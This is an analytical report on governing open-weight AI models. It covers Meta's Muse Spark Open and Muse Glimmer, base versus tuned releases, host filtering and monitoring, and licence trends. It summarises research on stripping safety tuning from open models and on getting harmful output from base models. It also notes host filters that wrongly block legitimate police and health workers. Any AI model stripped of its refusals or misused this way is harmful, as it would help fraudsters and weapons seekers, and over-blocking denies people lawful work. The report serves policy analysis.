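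Meta faced this problem on 15 October 2026, when it published the weights of a related model, Muse Spark Open. In *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), Meta said the model had received "additional safety post-training" because open weights raise considerations of their own. Meta reported strong safeguards in every risk category it measured and said the model met the release thresholds in its safety framework, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. It put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report.

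Riley (2026), in *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*, writes that Meta started from Muse Spark 1.2 and added extra training so that the model would hold up without the guardrails of Meta's own services. Mint reports that Meta added it because people can modify open-weight models and deploy them independently.

The extra training fits the first purpose much better. It moves protection from Meta's servers into the default download, so it covers careless deployers who install nothing else. That is an improvement on expecting everyone to add a filter. The training helps less with modification, because further training can alter safety training too. In the same announcement, Meta tells developers they can tune Muse Spark Open for their own uses and names the software for doing so. Meta doesn't claim the new refusals would survive this tuning, and it doesn't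 mention tests on a retrained version in its summary.

The model's size may help for a while. It has 816 billion parameters and needs two high-end Mac Studio computers to run, whereas 41% of the models in 10a Labs' collection had between 3 and 8 billion parameters and fit on a laptop. But size won't stop a well-funded group, and hosting providers already offer the model to people who can't run it themselves.

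Researchers are looking for safeguards more durable than refusals. Özcan and colleagues mention tamper-resistant designs and methods that make a model forget dangerous knowledge, but note criticism that these either damage useful abilities or fail against determined users. The November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) reported evidence that removing harmful topics from pretraining text can prevent misuse more robustly. A hostile deployer would then have to supply the missing knowledge, which is harder than undoing a refusal. The update still judged technical protections for open-weight models immature overall.

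TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* reports that Meta is keeping a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed. Meta's Alexandr Wang said the company generally doesn't open-source its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, but didn't say how much each reason mattered. Unless the weights leak, as LLaMA's did, nobody outside Meta can retrain Muse Wonder or run it without Meta's filters.

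## Why release an untuned base model beside the chat version?

Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because people would run it without the protections on Meta's own services. With its main Llama releases, though, Meta also let people download the base model as it stood after pretraining, with no safety tuning.

### How the two versions reply

If someone types "How often should I water a cactus?" into both versions, the chat version answers the question, perhaps suggesting every two weeks in summer and less often in winter. The base model continues the text as if it were the start of a document. Many web pages list one question after another, so the base model might write "Why is my cactus turning yellow?" and then several more questions. It might also give an answer, since web pages contain those too.

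The chat version probably knows no more about a subject such as cacti than the base model, because both learned most of their facts in pretraining. Tuning mainly changes how the model responds to a prompt. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes predicting the next word as only a proxy for what people want from a model. Because a base model continues the text it is given, Meta told Llama 2 developers to word their prompts so that the answer would be the natural continuation. Meta's sample code for the Llama 4 Scout base model gives the model "Roses are red," to continue.

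Meta also tested the base and chat versions of Llama 2 on ToxiGen, which measures how often a model produces toxic text. The base versions did so 21% to 26% of the time, depending on size, and the chat versions at most 0.01%. ToxiGen concentrates on statements about minority groups, so a base model would produce toxic text far less often in conversations on unrelated topics. On TruthfulQA, a test of truthful and informative answers, the base versions scored 33% to 50% and the chat versions 57% to 64%.

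### What the model cards told developers

Meta released Llama 2 in three sizes, Llama 3 initially in two, and Llama 4 as Scout and Maverick, with a base and a tuned version of each. The model cards recommend the tuned versions for "assistant-like chat" and say that developers can adapt the base versions for other kinds of text generation. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* says that which version to fine-tune depends on the application.

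Meta advises developers to test and tune either version for safety before deploying it, but this takes much more work with the base model. The scam-advice charity could test the chat version and find that its refusals were good enough. With the base model, it would have to write its own examples of good refusals and train the model on them.

The Llama 4 Scout base page could easily confuse a hurried reader. It describes Meta's efforts to reduce unnecessary refusals and remove "preachy" language, but that work went into the tuned version. The page also includes standard Hugging Face instructions for sending the model a chat message. Meta lists the base model's scores for reasoning, coding, languages and images, but no safety scores like those in the Llama 2 card.

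A deployer who picked the base model by mistake would probably notice, because it can respond to questions with more questions. The greater danger is that a deployer fine-tunes the base model into a chatbot using only examples of helpful answers. The chatbot would look like a finished product but would have had no safety tuning. Professionally made models can also lack safety tuning. *TuCo* (2025) notes that the tuning data for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma included safety examples, whereas Mistral's model and Vicuna, a chat model that researchers built from Llama, were tuned only to follow instructions.

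### Reasons to publish the base version

Some developers don't want a chatbot. A company that needs a model to complete computer code or sort patents has little use for conversational habits and may have to train them away. A base model can also suit developers working in languages the chat version doesn't support. Meta pretrained Llama 4 on 200 languages but supports only 12 of them. A publisher that wants a model to write Welsh, which isn't one of the 12, could teach the base model Welsh style directly, without first undoing habits that Meta taught the chat version in other languages.

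*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) lists low-resource languages and specialised professional tasks among the benefits of open weights. That argument applies to open-weight models generally, and a tuned model can also learn Welsh, so the case for the base version rests on convenience and quality, and its strength varies by project. A publisher that adapts the base version for Welsh would give up less safety than it would in English, because a developer's safety tuning may not work well in a language it never covered. But the publisher would also be responsible for safe use in Welsh, because Meta assigns that responsibility to anyone who adds a language.

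Researchers have a stronger case, because they need to see a model before and after safety tuning to find out what the tuning does. *TuCo* tries to measure how much fine-tuning contributes to each response, which would be hard to do with the tuned model alone. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its models of that name, argued that the tuning behind products such as ChatGPT was often opaque and hard to reproduce, which held back research on alignment (making models behave as people intend).

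Some researchers can pretrain their own models instead. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) tests models immediately after pretraining, after standard tuning that includes refusal examples, and then after harmless fine-tuning on maths problems. This can separate the effects of each stage. But pretraining Llama 4 Scout took 5 million hours on high-end graphics chips, which no ordinary university could afford. Researchers can study an untuned model of that size only if a developer publishes it.

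The third reason is that a base model lets deployers avoid the developer's decisions about tone and what to refuse, which every chat model reflects. Meta's suggested system prompt for Llama 4, for example, tells the model not to refuse prompts on political and social issues and never to lecture people "to be nicer or more inclusive", which only some deployers will like. A deployer who only dislikes the tone can rewrite the system prompt, which is much easier than tuning a base model.

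The argument for releasing base models is stronger for creative work. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) argues that current tuning methods may erode useful abilities that the base model had. A novelist who wants twenty different openings for a story might therefore get more variety from the base version. But the paper's ethics statement says that the paper is not a call to make "large and untested base models" widely available, and that it supports only the deployment of safe systems to the general public.

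### Is the base version easier to misuse?

The obvious objection to publishing a base model is that it lacks the developer's main protection. It was never trained to refuse requests, so nobody has to remove its refusals. Llama's acceptable-use policy bans removing safety measures, but that ban doesn't clearly cover someone who tunes the base model without adding refusals, since she hasn't removed anything. The rest of the policy still applies to what she does with the model.

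Base models can be misused even though they are bad at following instructions, a weakness that many people once thought protected them. A fraudster who asks a base model for a phishing email may get a list of questions about phishing instead. But in *Unveiling the Misuse Potential of Base Large Language Models via In-Context Learning*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave base models malicious instructions and compared the risk of the outputs with that of models fine-tuned for malicious purposes. The base models could reach a similar level of risk, and the user did not need specialist knowledge or to train the model further.

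This result concerns what a base model can be made to do, whereas *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (Messenger, 2026) tested ordinary requests, giving the same 20 harmful prompts to 14 small models. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B complied with 75% of them and the tuned version with 57%. A tuned Mistral model complied with 95%, more than the Llama base model, which fits the point in *TuCo* that Mistral tuned only for instruction-following.

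The gap between the two Llama versions is only three or four prompts, so chance could explain much of it. The scoring may also exaggerate how much help the base model gave. Messenger's software looked for refusal phrases near the start of each response, and a base model that wanders off topic seldom writes one. He spot-checked the results and found them accurate, but a response without a refusal can still be useless to a criminal.

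Together, the two studies suggest that the label "base" is a poor guide to risk. Some tuned models refuse very little, and a base model's awkwardness does little to stop a determined user.

### How much does withholding the base model add?

Users can cheaply remove a tuned model's refusals, so hostile users can get a model that complies even if the developer withholds the base version. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) reports that original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous biology requests, while versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%. The altered models did about as well as the originals on a test of hazardous biological knowledge, so Meta's safety tuning had limited Llama's answers without reducing its knowledge.

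An altered chat model is also more convenient than a base model because it still follows instructions, so a fraudster with access to both would probably choose the chat model. OpenAI warned in a 2022 paper that making models better at following instructions also makes them easier to misuse.

Withholding the base version may matter more for the largest models. Tse and colleagues point out that running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise, which limits the risk mostly to well-resourced groups. A group that could run an 800-billion-parameter model but not retrain it would have a version without refusals as soon as the developer published the base model. If the developer released only the chat version, the group would have to wait, perhaps not for long, until someone else made a version without refusals.

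Withholding the base model probably mainly benefits people who mean no harm. A company that can get only the tuned version has to fine-tune that, which may weaken its refusals, as Qi and Zeng's experiments with harmless data showed, but some are likely to remain. A company that starts from the base model has no refusals unless it adds them. But withholding the base model also denies the Welsh publisher and the alignment researcher the version they wanted.

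A developer can't recall a base version once it is out, but it can ease this trade-off by publishing the tuned model first, seeing what people do with it, and releasing the base version some months later.

Developers can also build protection into pretraining, so that both versions inherit it. Meta filtered Llama 4's pretraining data as a first step against child sexual abuse material. According to *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI went further with gpt-oss, filtering out harmful content, especially hazardous knowledge about biology, and cutting several biology-related datasets by about half. If filtering works, it would weaken the objection to publishing base models, at least for dangers that depend on specialist knowledge. It would do little about fraud, because a model doesn't need such knowledge to write a convincing email.

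### Which developers publish base versions?

Practice varies between developers, and sometimes between model sizes from the same developer. The table covers one or two major releases from each of six developers. Sizes are total parameters, in billions.

| Developer | Release | Base and tuned versions | Tuned version only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 4, April 2025 | 109, 400 | None |
| Meta | Muse Glimmer, August 2026 | None | 30 |
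| Google | Gemma 3, March 2025 | 1, 4, 12, 27 | None |
| Alibaba | Qwen3, April 2025 | 0.6, 1.7, 4, 8, 14, 30 | 32, 235 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.1, August 2025 | 671 | None |
| Mistral | Mistral Small 3.1, March 2025 | 24 | None |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss, August 2025 | None | 20, 120 |

Neither a developer's nationality nor a model's size explains which base versions are released. DeepSeek published the base version of a very large model, while Alibaba held back those of its two largest Qwen3 models. OpenAI published none, even for a model small enough to run on a good home computer. Developers may withhold base versions for safety, but also to avoid helping competitors. Cursor, for example, built a valuable product by continuing the pretraining of Kimi K2.5, which another company had developed.

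Meta released an untuned base model with Llama 4, but its full list of what it released for Muse Glimmer doesn't include one. The list includes full-precision weights, two compressed versions, an image encoder and a small model that speeds up generation. Meta labels the full-precision weights "Base model" in its Hugging Face collection, but there the phrase seems to mean the uncompressed original rather than an untuned model.

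Meta released a single Muse Glimmer model, so anyone who adapts it starts with Meta's choices already in the weights. The fine-tuning example in Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) starts from that model. Some of the model's behaviours are hard to avoid. For example, users can control how long it reasons before answering but can't switch the reasoning off.

The Welsh publisher can't get an untuned Muse Glimmer, but it could still download the base version of Gemma 3 or Llama 4, both of which are more than a year older.

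## Can cloud and inference hosts enforce what the developer cannot?

Many people who use an open-weight model rent it from a hosting provider and never handle the weights. The host sees prompts that the developer can't, so hosting restores much of the control the developer gave up by publishing the weights.

Suppose a fraudster rents a Llama model from a cloud host to write emails for a fake investment firm. The host has his account details and probably a payment card. It can screen his prompts and the responses with a filter he can't remove, notice that he has asked for hundreds of versions of the same email, and close his account. He loses access immediately, and nobody has to prove in court who owns the weights. Criminals seem to care about account bans, since Check Point found them trying self-hosted models partly to avoid them.

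But a host usually knows only its direct customer. When Cursor ran Kimi K2.5 through Fireworks AI, Fireworks's customer was Cursor, and the programmers typing requests had accounts with Cursor. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to models hosted by other companies, adds another intermediary between host and user. If the fraudster works through someone else's chatbot, the host may see his prompts mixed with thousands of others and have to ask the chatbot's owner to identify him.

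The operator of a model repository can ask people to fill in a form before they download a file, and can label or delete the file. After the download, the operator knows no more about the model's use than the developer does. Some companies both offer models for download and host them. Muse Spark Open, for example, is available for download from Microsoft's and Amazon's platforms as well as from Hugging Face, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open*. People can also use it through API platforms including Baseten, Fireworks AI, Groq, Modal, Nebius, OpenRouter and Together AI.

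### Whose rules the customer accepts

Microsoft passes on Meta's rules by contract. Its terms for the Llama 3 and Llama 4 models it sells through its Foundry service name Meta as a third-party beneficiary, so Meta can enforce them against a customer even though the customer's contract is with Microsoft. This removes one of the difficulties Henderson and Lemley describe, because a business with an Azure account has plainly agreed to a contract. Meta would still have to find out about a breach and show that it was entitled to a remedy.

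The terms on Azure include the indemnity, the "Built with Llama" badge and the EU limit on multimodal models, but they differ from Meta's own on the threshold of 700 million users. Meta's licence counts users once, in the month before a model's release, while Microsoft's terms refer to "the preceding calendar month" and mention no release date. A start-up that passes the threshold in 2027 could keep running its downloaded copy of Llama 4 but, on a literal reading, lose the right to use it on Azure.

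Microsoft's use restrictions for Llama are also shorter. They forbid activities that risk death or bodily harm, with examples concerning military, nuclear and espionage uses and weapons laws, but don't mention power grids, disinformation or the removal of safety measures. The electric company that Meta bars from using Llama on the grid could argue that Microsoft's terms allow its project as long as it endangers nobody. That would be risky, because Meta's licence is written to bind anyone who uses the model, and Microsoft has its own code of conduct.

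Other developers have stricter terms on Azure. A customer that builds an app on a model from Black Forest Labs, a developer of image generators, must bind its users to an acceptable-use policy and cut off any user it knows is breaking the rules. It must also monitor for abuse, and either filter content or review it before displaying it. Meta recommends most of these steps to people who deploy Llama, but does not require them.

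Mistral's terms forbid customers to bypass its moderation or carry out "any vulnerability, penetration, or similar testing" of its models. Yet Microsoft advises customers to run their own safety evaluations of every model, and its evaluation tool includes tests for jailbreaks. Deployers of Mistral models could reasonably be unsure which instruction to follow.

Amazon's cloud division, AWS, does more of the enforcement itself. It may use automated tools on its Bedrock service to detect breaches of its own terms or those of a model's developer, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. It can suspend customers who break the rules or don't answer its questions. AWS gives model developers no access to the accounts that run their models.

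Databricks, which sells data and AI services, makes customers responsible for complying with the licence and acceptable-use policy of each Llama model it offers. Its *Applicable model developer licenses and terms* links to these documents. The list covers only developers' terms, so Databricks may monitor its service under separate rules.

A host can also add rules to a model that was released without any. Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, which doesn't prohibit any uses, but anyone who tries it on NVIDIA's service has to accept NVIDIA's trial terms and its Open Model Agreement.

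### What the hosts filter and monitor

Microsoft applies a filter by default to every Foundry model except audio models. For text models, the filter checks both prompts and responses for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm, and blocks anything it rates as medium severity or higher. Separate checks detect attempts to manipulate the model and copyrighted text or code in its responses.

The default list has no category for fraud, hacking or election falsehoods. The fraudster's emails would probably pass because they contain no hatred, violence or sex. For two Llama 3.2 models that accept images, Microsoft's filter checks only the text.

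Any customer can change the severity threshold. Turning the filter partly or fully off requires Microsoft's approval, which is open only to customers who deal with a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible programme. Microsoft's *Guardrails & controls for Models sold by Azure (classic)* describes looser rules in the company's older portal, where customers can turn the filter off with a toggle. The filter also doesn't apply if they reach the model through certain other APIs. A default filter with a toggle still protects the users of careless customers, who leave it on, but it takes an approval rule to hinder malicious customers.

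Microsoft has a second layer that looks at behaviour over time. For its OpenAI models, it uses classifiers to label harmful prompts and responses, then searches for patterns that suggest violations of its code of conduct. An AI model reviews suspicious cases, and Microsoft employees may review those where the model isn't confident enough. According to its privacy documentation, Microsoft also analyses prompts and responses for the other models it sells directly. This layer is more likely than the filter to catch someone who sends hundreds of similar messages that each look harmless.

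AWS keeps all traffic to two of Anthropic's closed models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, for up to 30 days, and its staff may read whatever its classifiers flag. For OpenAI's closed models, it keeps only the flagged traffic. It exempts OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models from this storage rule without giving a reason. Perhaps OpenAI didn't ask for the storage, or perhaps AWS sees little point in storing the traffic of customers who could download the same model and run it unobserved. Either way, AWS isn't making full use of its advantage over the developer in monitoring how the models are used.

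In June 2026, AWS said it could run classifiers on models that customers had fine-tuned on Bedrock, and warned that a fine-tuning job might fail if automated tests found responses inconsistent with the original developer's licence or policies. The scam-advice charity could learn from such a test that fine-tuning on its old emails had weakened the model's refusals. The October version of the document on AWS's European site does not mention the test, but AWS says its services vary by region, so it may still run the test elsewhere.

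Hosts also make mistakes with lawful customers. AWS wrote on its public-sector blog that safety systems on Bedrock "can't distinguish between malicious intent and legitimate business need", giving the examples of police analysts reading threats and health workers handling notes about patients in crisis.

### Renting a machine instead of a model

Microsoft also offers managed compute, in which it copies the weights to virtual machines reserved for one customer and charges for the machines' time. Microsoft says the customer runs the infrastructure and has to connect a safety filter itself if it wants one. This is close to downloading the weights, except that Microsoft owns the machines.

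According to Microsoft, Foundry's older catalogue lists over 1,900 models, the vast majority of them from partners and the community. Microsoft evaluates the models it sells directly but has not evaluated the open models it takes from Hugging Face or Fireworks AI. Being billed by Microsoft is therefore weak evidence that anyone has tested or filtered a model.

| Arrangement | Rules that apply | What the host does | What it leaves to the customer |
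|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, models it sells directly | Microsoft's, plus some developers' terms | Filters by default and monitors for abuse | Choosing a suitable model, testing it and adding safeguards |
| Microsoft, managed compute | Microsoft's and the model's licence | Supplies the machines and sells a filter separately | Connecting the filter and running the infrastructure |
| Amazon Bedrock | AWS's and the developer's | May detect abuse automatically and suspend access | Responsibility for prompts and responses, including those of end users |
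| Databricks | Its own and the developer's | Links to the developer's terms | Complying with those terms |

A host could monitor some reserved machines as well. AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection* describes automated checks on the prompts and responses of customers who run Amazon's own Nova Forge models on its SageMaker service. AWS can do this because it supplies the software that handles the requests. When a customer rents an empty machine and installs all the software herself, the cloud company sees much less and would have to search inside the machine to inspect her prompts.

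### What a repository can do

A gated download is the repository's nearest equivalent to an account. To download Llama 4, for example, users must fill in Meta's registration form. The developer can choose to approve requests one by one. Muse Spark Open is also gated, according to Mixpeek, a company that sells search software.

The gate is more useful for proving that a contract exists than for keeping people out. Users can give false names, and anyone who passes the gate can publish an ungated copy. Llama derivatives with their refusals removed have spread this way because the repository does not automatically apply the original model's gate to its derivatives.

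Hugging Face can also label a model as unsuitable for all audiences, though most of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues collected had no such label. Its strongest power is to remove a model. In June 2022 it disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, which the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on one of the most abusive sections of the message board 4chan and then used to post there automatically. People who had already downloaded the file kept it. The prolific uploader whom 10a Labs described also disappeared, but it is unclear whether Hugging Face removed the account or the uploader deleted it.

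From 1 January 2027, California will bar platforms that offer model weights or source code for download from knowingly making available a generative AI system that does not put the state's required disclosures in its output. AB 853, the 2025 law that created this duty, also delayed the start of the state's rules on marking AI-generated content. SB 1000 has since rewritten other parts of the rules, so the wording in force in January 2027 may differ.

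The new duty concerns what a model can do, so Hugging Face wouldn't need to see anyone using the model. It also avoids the weakness of the earlier licensing rule, which required developers to act against licensees they couldn't see. But the disclosures don't apply to text, which is all that Muse Glimmer produces. The rule probably doesn't affect Muse Spark Open either, since IT-Online's *Intel throws support behind Meta's Muse Spark Open* (2026) calls it an "any-to-text" model. The rule should matter more for image generators.

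The word "knowingly" limits the duty further. Hugging Face hosts well over a million models and would have to run an image generator to learn whether it adds the marks. If the platform breaks the law only once it knows a model lacks them, the easiest course is to wait for complaints, as it already does with uncensored models. Testing the most popular image generators would cover most downloads with modest effort, but AB 853 doesn't clearly require that.

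### Why the size of the model matters

A host's control over users depends on how much they need the host. To run a model, a computer has to hold all of its parameters in fast memory, so the memory needed is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the size of each. Developers usually publish parameters at 16 bits (2 bytes) each and compress them to 8 or 4 bits to save space, which reduces accuracy somewhat.

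memory in gigabytes ≈ billions of parameters × bytes per parameter

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Glimmer, 30 billion parameters | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB |
| Muse Spark Open, 816 billion parameters | 1,632 GB | 816 GB | 408 GB |

Real systems need somewhat more memory, because they also store the conversation and usually leave a few parts uncompressed. According to Digital Trends, the full version of Muse Glimmer takes 64 GB, and compressed versions for machines with 32 GB or 24 GB lose 0.2% and 1% of its accuracy, respectively. An 18 GB version fits on one RTX 5090, a gaming graphics card, together with a small model that speeds up its replies, according to LMSYS's *SGLang Adds Day-0 Support for Muse Glimmer* (2026). The card's owner can run this version without a host, an account or an internet connection.

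Muse Spark Open needs about 1,000 GB of memory to run locally, according to Engadget's *Meta built a huge open-weight AI model for Macs* (2026). Only 42 billion of its parameters are active at any one time, which mainly saves computation. The rest must still be in memory because the model may use any of them next. Four Mac Studios with 256 GB each would be enough and would cost roughly $38,000.

Renting is far cheaper for anyone with modest needs. At a hypothetical price of $4 per million tokens, 10,000 emails of 300 tokens each would cost $12. Most individuals and small firms that want Muse Spark Open will therefore go through a host. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* notes that running open-weight models at scale can also take considerable technical expertise.

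This gives hosts the most influence over the most capable models, which is where regulators would want it. Larger organisations can still run these models without a host. Intel says that a server with four of its upcoming graphics cards can hold a model of this size in an ordinary air-cooled data centre, IT-Online reports. Each card has at least 160 GB of memory, or 640 GB for four, which would hold the model at 4 bits per parameter but not at 8. Intel is describing its own unreleased product, but the arithmetic supports its claim, and a large company or an army could easily afford the equipment.

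The fraudster, meanwhile, has no need of 816 billion parameters. Muse Glimmer can write his emails on a graphics card he may already own.

### Proposals to make hosts a checkpoint

Wan and colleagues' suggestion that cloud hosts monitor their customers is one version of a broader idea. In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that companies that rent out computing power could secure AI systems, keep records for policymakers, verify what customers are doing and act against those who break the rules. They reasoned that a few companies own most of the large data centres and already have contracts with their users, so a government can reach many developers and deployers through those companies.

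In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained large models capable of helping with cyberattacks. The reporting duty covered training, so it wouldn't have applied to someone who rented a machine to run a finished Llama model. That duty also rested on an executive order that President Trump revoked a year later.

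A checkpoint could be simpler for hosted open-weight models. Governments could require hosts to run a default filter, check the identity of customers who want it switched off, and close accounts that repeatedly break the rules. Microsoft's approval process already works roughly like this for the models it sells directly. Developers have some leverage too, because large hosts of Muse Spark Open need a separate agreement with Meta, and Meta could write such conditions into it. Meta may not do so, however, since the requirement for an agreement depends on revenue rather than safety.

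Privacy is a serious objection to enforcement by hosts, because a host can only detect misuse by examining what people type. A hospital or law firm may choose an open-weight model precisely to keep its records away from other companies. In response to this concern, AWS exempts some business customers of Claude Fable from its 30-day storage rule until the end of 2026. It plans to let them provide the storage and hold the encryption keys themselves. That would suit a hospital better than having AWS store its prompts, but automated checks would still have to scan them.

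Monitoring also costs money. Customers on Microsoft's older portal may pay separately for the filter, and when it blocks a request they pay for both the check and the model's work. Filtering adds proportionally more to the cost of serving cheap models. Llama Guard 4 has two-fifths as many parameters as Muse Glimmer, so checking every prompt and response with it would noticeably raise a host's cost of serving Muse Glimmer. A rule could allow lighter filters for small models, but careless people are most likely to use those models.

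Competition makes voluntary filtering hard to sustain. At least seven companies rent out Muse Spark Open, and a customer who finds one too strict can try another without changing the model. Venice.ai attracts customers with a model that rarely refuses. A legal minimum would protect cautious hosts from losing business to careless ones, but only in the country that passed it. A host abroad can run the same weights, and a user in California would notice little difference. To prevent this, a government would have to block foreign services or persuade other countries to adopt similar rules.

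Strict rules for hosts could also push customers towards private servers, where nobody monitors use. SentinelLABS' scan of exposed machines showed that owners sometimes leave these servers accessible to strangers. The risk is greatest with models the size of Muse Glimmer and slight with Muse Spark Open, which most people can't afford to run. A government could reasonably limit identity checks to hosts of the largest models and ask only for default filters on smaller ones.

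The size limit would need regular revision. Meta made Muse Glimmer by training a small model to imitate a larger Muse model, and if other developers keep doing this, models that fit on a home computer will in time have abilities that now require a rented data centre.

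## Why have developers moved to Apache and MIT licences?

Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0 on 10 August 2026 and attached no rules of its own, though a host such as NVIDIA can add some. Sixteen months earlier, Meta had released Llama 4 with a long list of forbidden uses. Several other developers had made a similar change before Meta.

### The licences on popular models

Chae and colleagues sorted the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face by licence in January 2026. The table shows the main groups.

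| Terms | Models | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive licence | 307 | 61.4% |
| Custom licence that includes an acceptable-use policy (AUP), such as Llama's | 89 | 17.8% |
| Google's Gemma terms, with a separate prohibited-use policy | 17 | 3.4% |
| No explicit licence | 75 | 15.0% |

Apache 2.0 covered 223 of the models and MIT covered 63. The second and third rows together make up the 21.2% of models with an acceptable-use policy.

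Alibaba has a large influence on these figures. Its Qwen models account for 96 of the 500 models and almost a third of the permissive group. If Alibaba had written its usage policy into the Qwen licences, the share of models with an AUP would have been 40.4%.

Whether a licence counts as permissive is also a matter of judgement. Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 in July 2025 under a modified MIT licence that requires very successful products to display the model's name. ScanCode LicenseDB's *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025* classes that licence as permissive, while Chae and colleagues call modified MIT licences partially restrictive and leave them out of the 61.4%.

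The survey was taken on one day, so it cannot show a trend, and it includes old models that people still download, such as Meta's OPT. The terms of successive releases are better evidence of a change.

| Developer | Earlier terms | Later terms |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Research-only licence for some large models, 2024 | Apache 2.0 for Mistral Small 3, January 2025 |
| Alibaba | Own licence with a threshold of 100 million monthly users, 2023 | Apache 2.0 for most Qwen2 models, June 2024, and all the open Qwen3 models, April 2025 |
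| DeepSeek | Own licence with use restrictions for V3, December 2024 | MIT for R1, January 2025 |
| OpenAI | No open-weight language model between GPT-2 in 2019 and gpt-oss | Apache 2.0 for gpt-oss, August 2025 |
| Google | Own terms with a prohibited-use policy for Gemma 3, March 2025 | Apache 2.0 for Gemma 4, April 2026 |
| Meta | Own licence with an AUP for Llama 4, April 2025 | Apache 2.0 for Muse Glimmer, August 2026 |

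Only DeepSeek, Google and Meta dropped a list of forbidden uses when they changed licences. Mistral and Alibaba mainly dropped commercial terms. Mistral had already used Apache 2.0 for its first model in 2023.

DeepSeek originally released V3 under its own agreement, but it released R1 and later models under MIT, which has caused some confusion. Chae and colleagues write that DeepSeek's non-distilled models come with its own agreement, whose use restrictions cover military work, personal data and discrimination, among other things. Financial Express describes DeepSeek's models as available under permissive licences such as MIT. DeepSeek also made smaller models by training Llama and Qwen models to imitate R1, and these carry the original model's terms as well as MIT. A company that downloads one built on Llama therefore still has to follow Meta's list of forbidden uses.

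### Why a usage policy adds little to an Apache licence

Suppose the electric company that cannot use Llama on its grid downloads a Qwen model under Apache 2.0 instead. Alibaba might object, because its usage policy includes rules on high-risk uses, but Chae and colleagues give several reasons why it would struggle to enforce them.

The company has never agreed to the policy. Nobody has to click or sign anything to use an Apache-licensed work, so the policy is at best a browsewrap agreement, which US courts generally don't enforce.

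Even if the company's lawyer had found and read the policy, the licence would still have favoured the company. Section 2 of Apache 2.0 grants a "perpetual" and "irrevocable" right to copy, modify and distribute the work. Section 4 sets conditions for passing it on, such as marking changes and keeping notices, but none of them concerns what the work is used for. Chae and colleagues conclude that Apache leaves "no doctrinal room for downstream use limitations". Their conclusion doesn't depend on Section 9, which they also cite, seemingly by mistake, as showing that users don't have to accept the licence. The text of Section 9 in their own appendix deals with people who offer warranties to their customers.

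A developer could require people to accept the policy before they download the weights. It would then have a contract with each of them, separate from the licence. But any of them could lawfully publish another copy under Apache 2.0, and people who downloaded that copy would not have agreed to the policy.

Alibaba may not have written its policy mainly for downloaded models. Chae and colleagues list warnings and removal among the penalties, which make sense for customers with accounts on Alibaba's own service but not for an electric company that has downloaded the model. The conflict the paper identifies may therefore be partly about scope. Still, a reader who finds the policy on the Qwen website could easily assume that it governs every copy of the model.

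With gpt-oss, OpenAI avoided most of the conflict between licence and usage policy because it asks users only to obey the law, which they must do anyway.

### What developers gain from a standard licence

Developers want people to use their models, and a permissive licence removes one reason not to. Openness helped Moonshot a great deal, according to Interconnected, a blog that covers Chinese technology companies. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to publish the weights of later ones. By July 2026 its Kimi K3 was on the front page of the New York Times.

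That is better evidence for publishing weights than for any particular licence. Llama became one of the most popular model families under Meta's own terms, so a custom licence doesn't put off most users if the model is good enough. The licence matters more when a company can choose between several models of similar quality. In the January 2026 survey, 286 of the 500 most popular models were under Apache 2.0 or MIT, so a developer with unusual terms was competing against many models with standard ones.

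Meta's plans for Muse also depend on wide adoption. Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* suggests that Muse Glimmer may appeal to companies and individuals who want to run models locally for privacy and control over their data. According to TechCentral.ie, Meta's Alexandr Wang expects open-source AI to dominate the industry and wants it to be centred in the United States, but he also welcomed the prospect of Chinese developers using Muse Spark Open. The Llama 4 terms, which withheld the model from everyone based in the EU, would fit poorly with these aims.

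Standard licences also save lawyers time. A bank's legal department can approve Apache 2.0 once and apply that decision to every later model released under it, whereas the Llama licence has changed between releases. The Llama licence also includes an indemnity. Apache 2.0 has no general indemnity, and it contains an express patent licence, which MIT lacks. Companies may plausibly prefer Apache models for these reasons, but the evidence is indirect because few explain publicly why they turned a model down.

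Lawyers may be too comfortable with Apache 2.0. It was written for software, and Chae and colleagues point out that it doesn't settle who has rights over a model's training data. An author whose book was used in training could still bring a claim, whatever licence the developer chose. Chae and colleagues also find it unclear whether "derivative works" include models trained on another model's output.

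### The value of calling a model open source

The Open Source Initiative does not approve software licences that ban use in particular fields, such as the military or medicine. In 2024 it published a separate definition for AI. According to Business Standard's *Meta gives US military access to its AI, raising ethical concerns*, the definition requires that people be able to use a system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it.

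Any list of forbidden uses fails the first requirement, even if it bans only chemical weapons. A developer that wants to call its model open source without dispute therefore has to drop the whole list.

A permissive licence doesn't fully solve this problem, because the AI definition also requires information about the training data, which few open-weight developers publish in enough detail.

### The European Union's lighter duties

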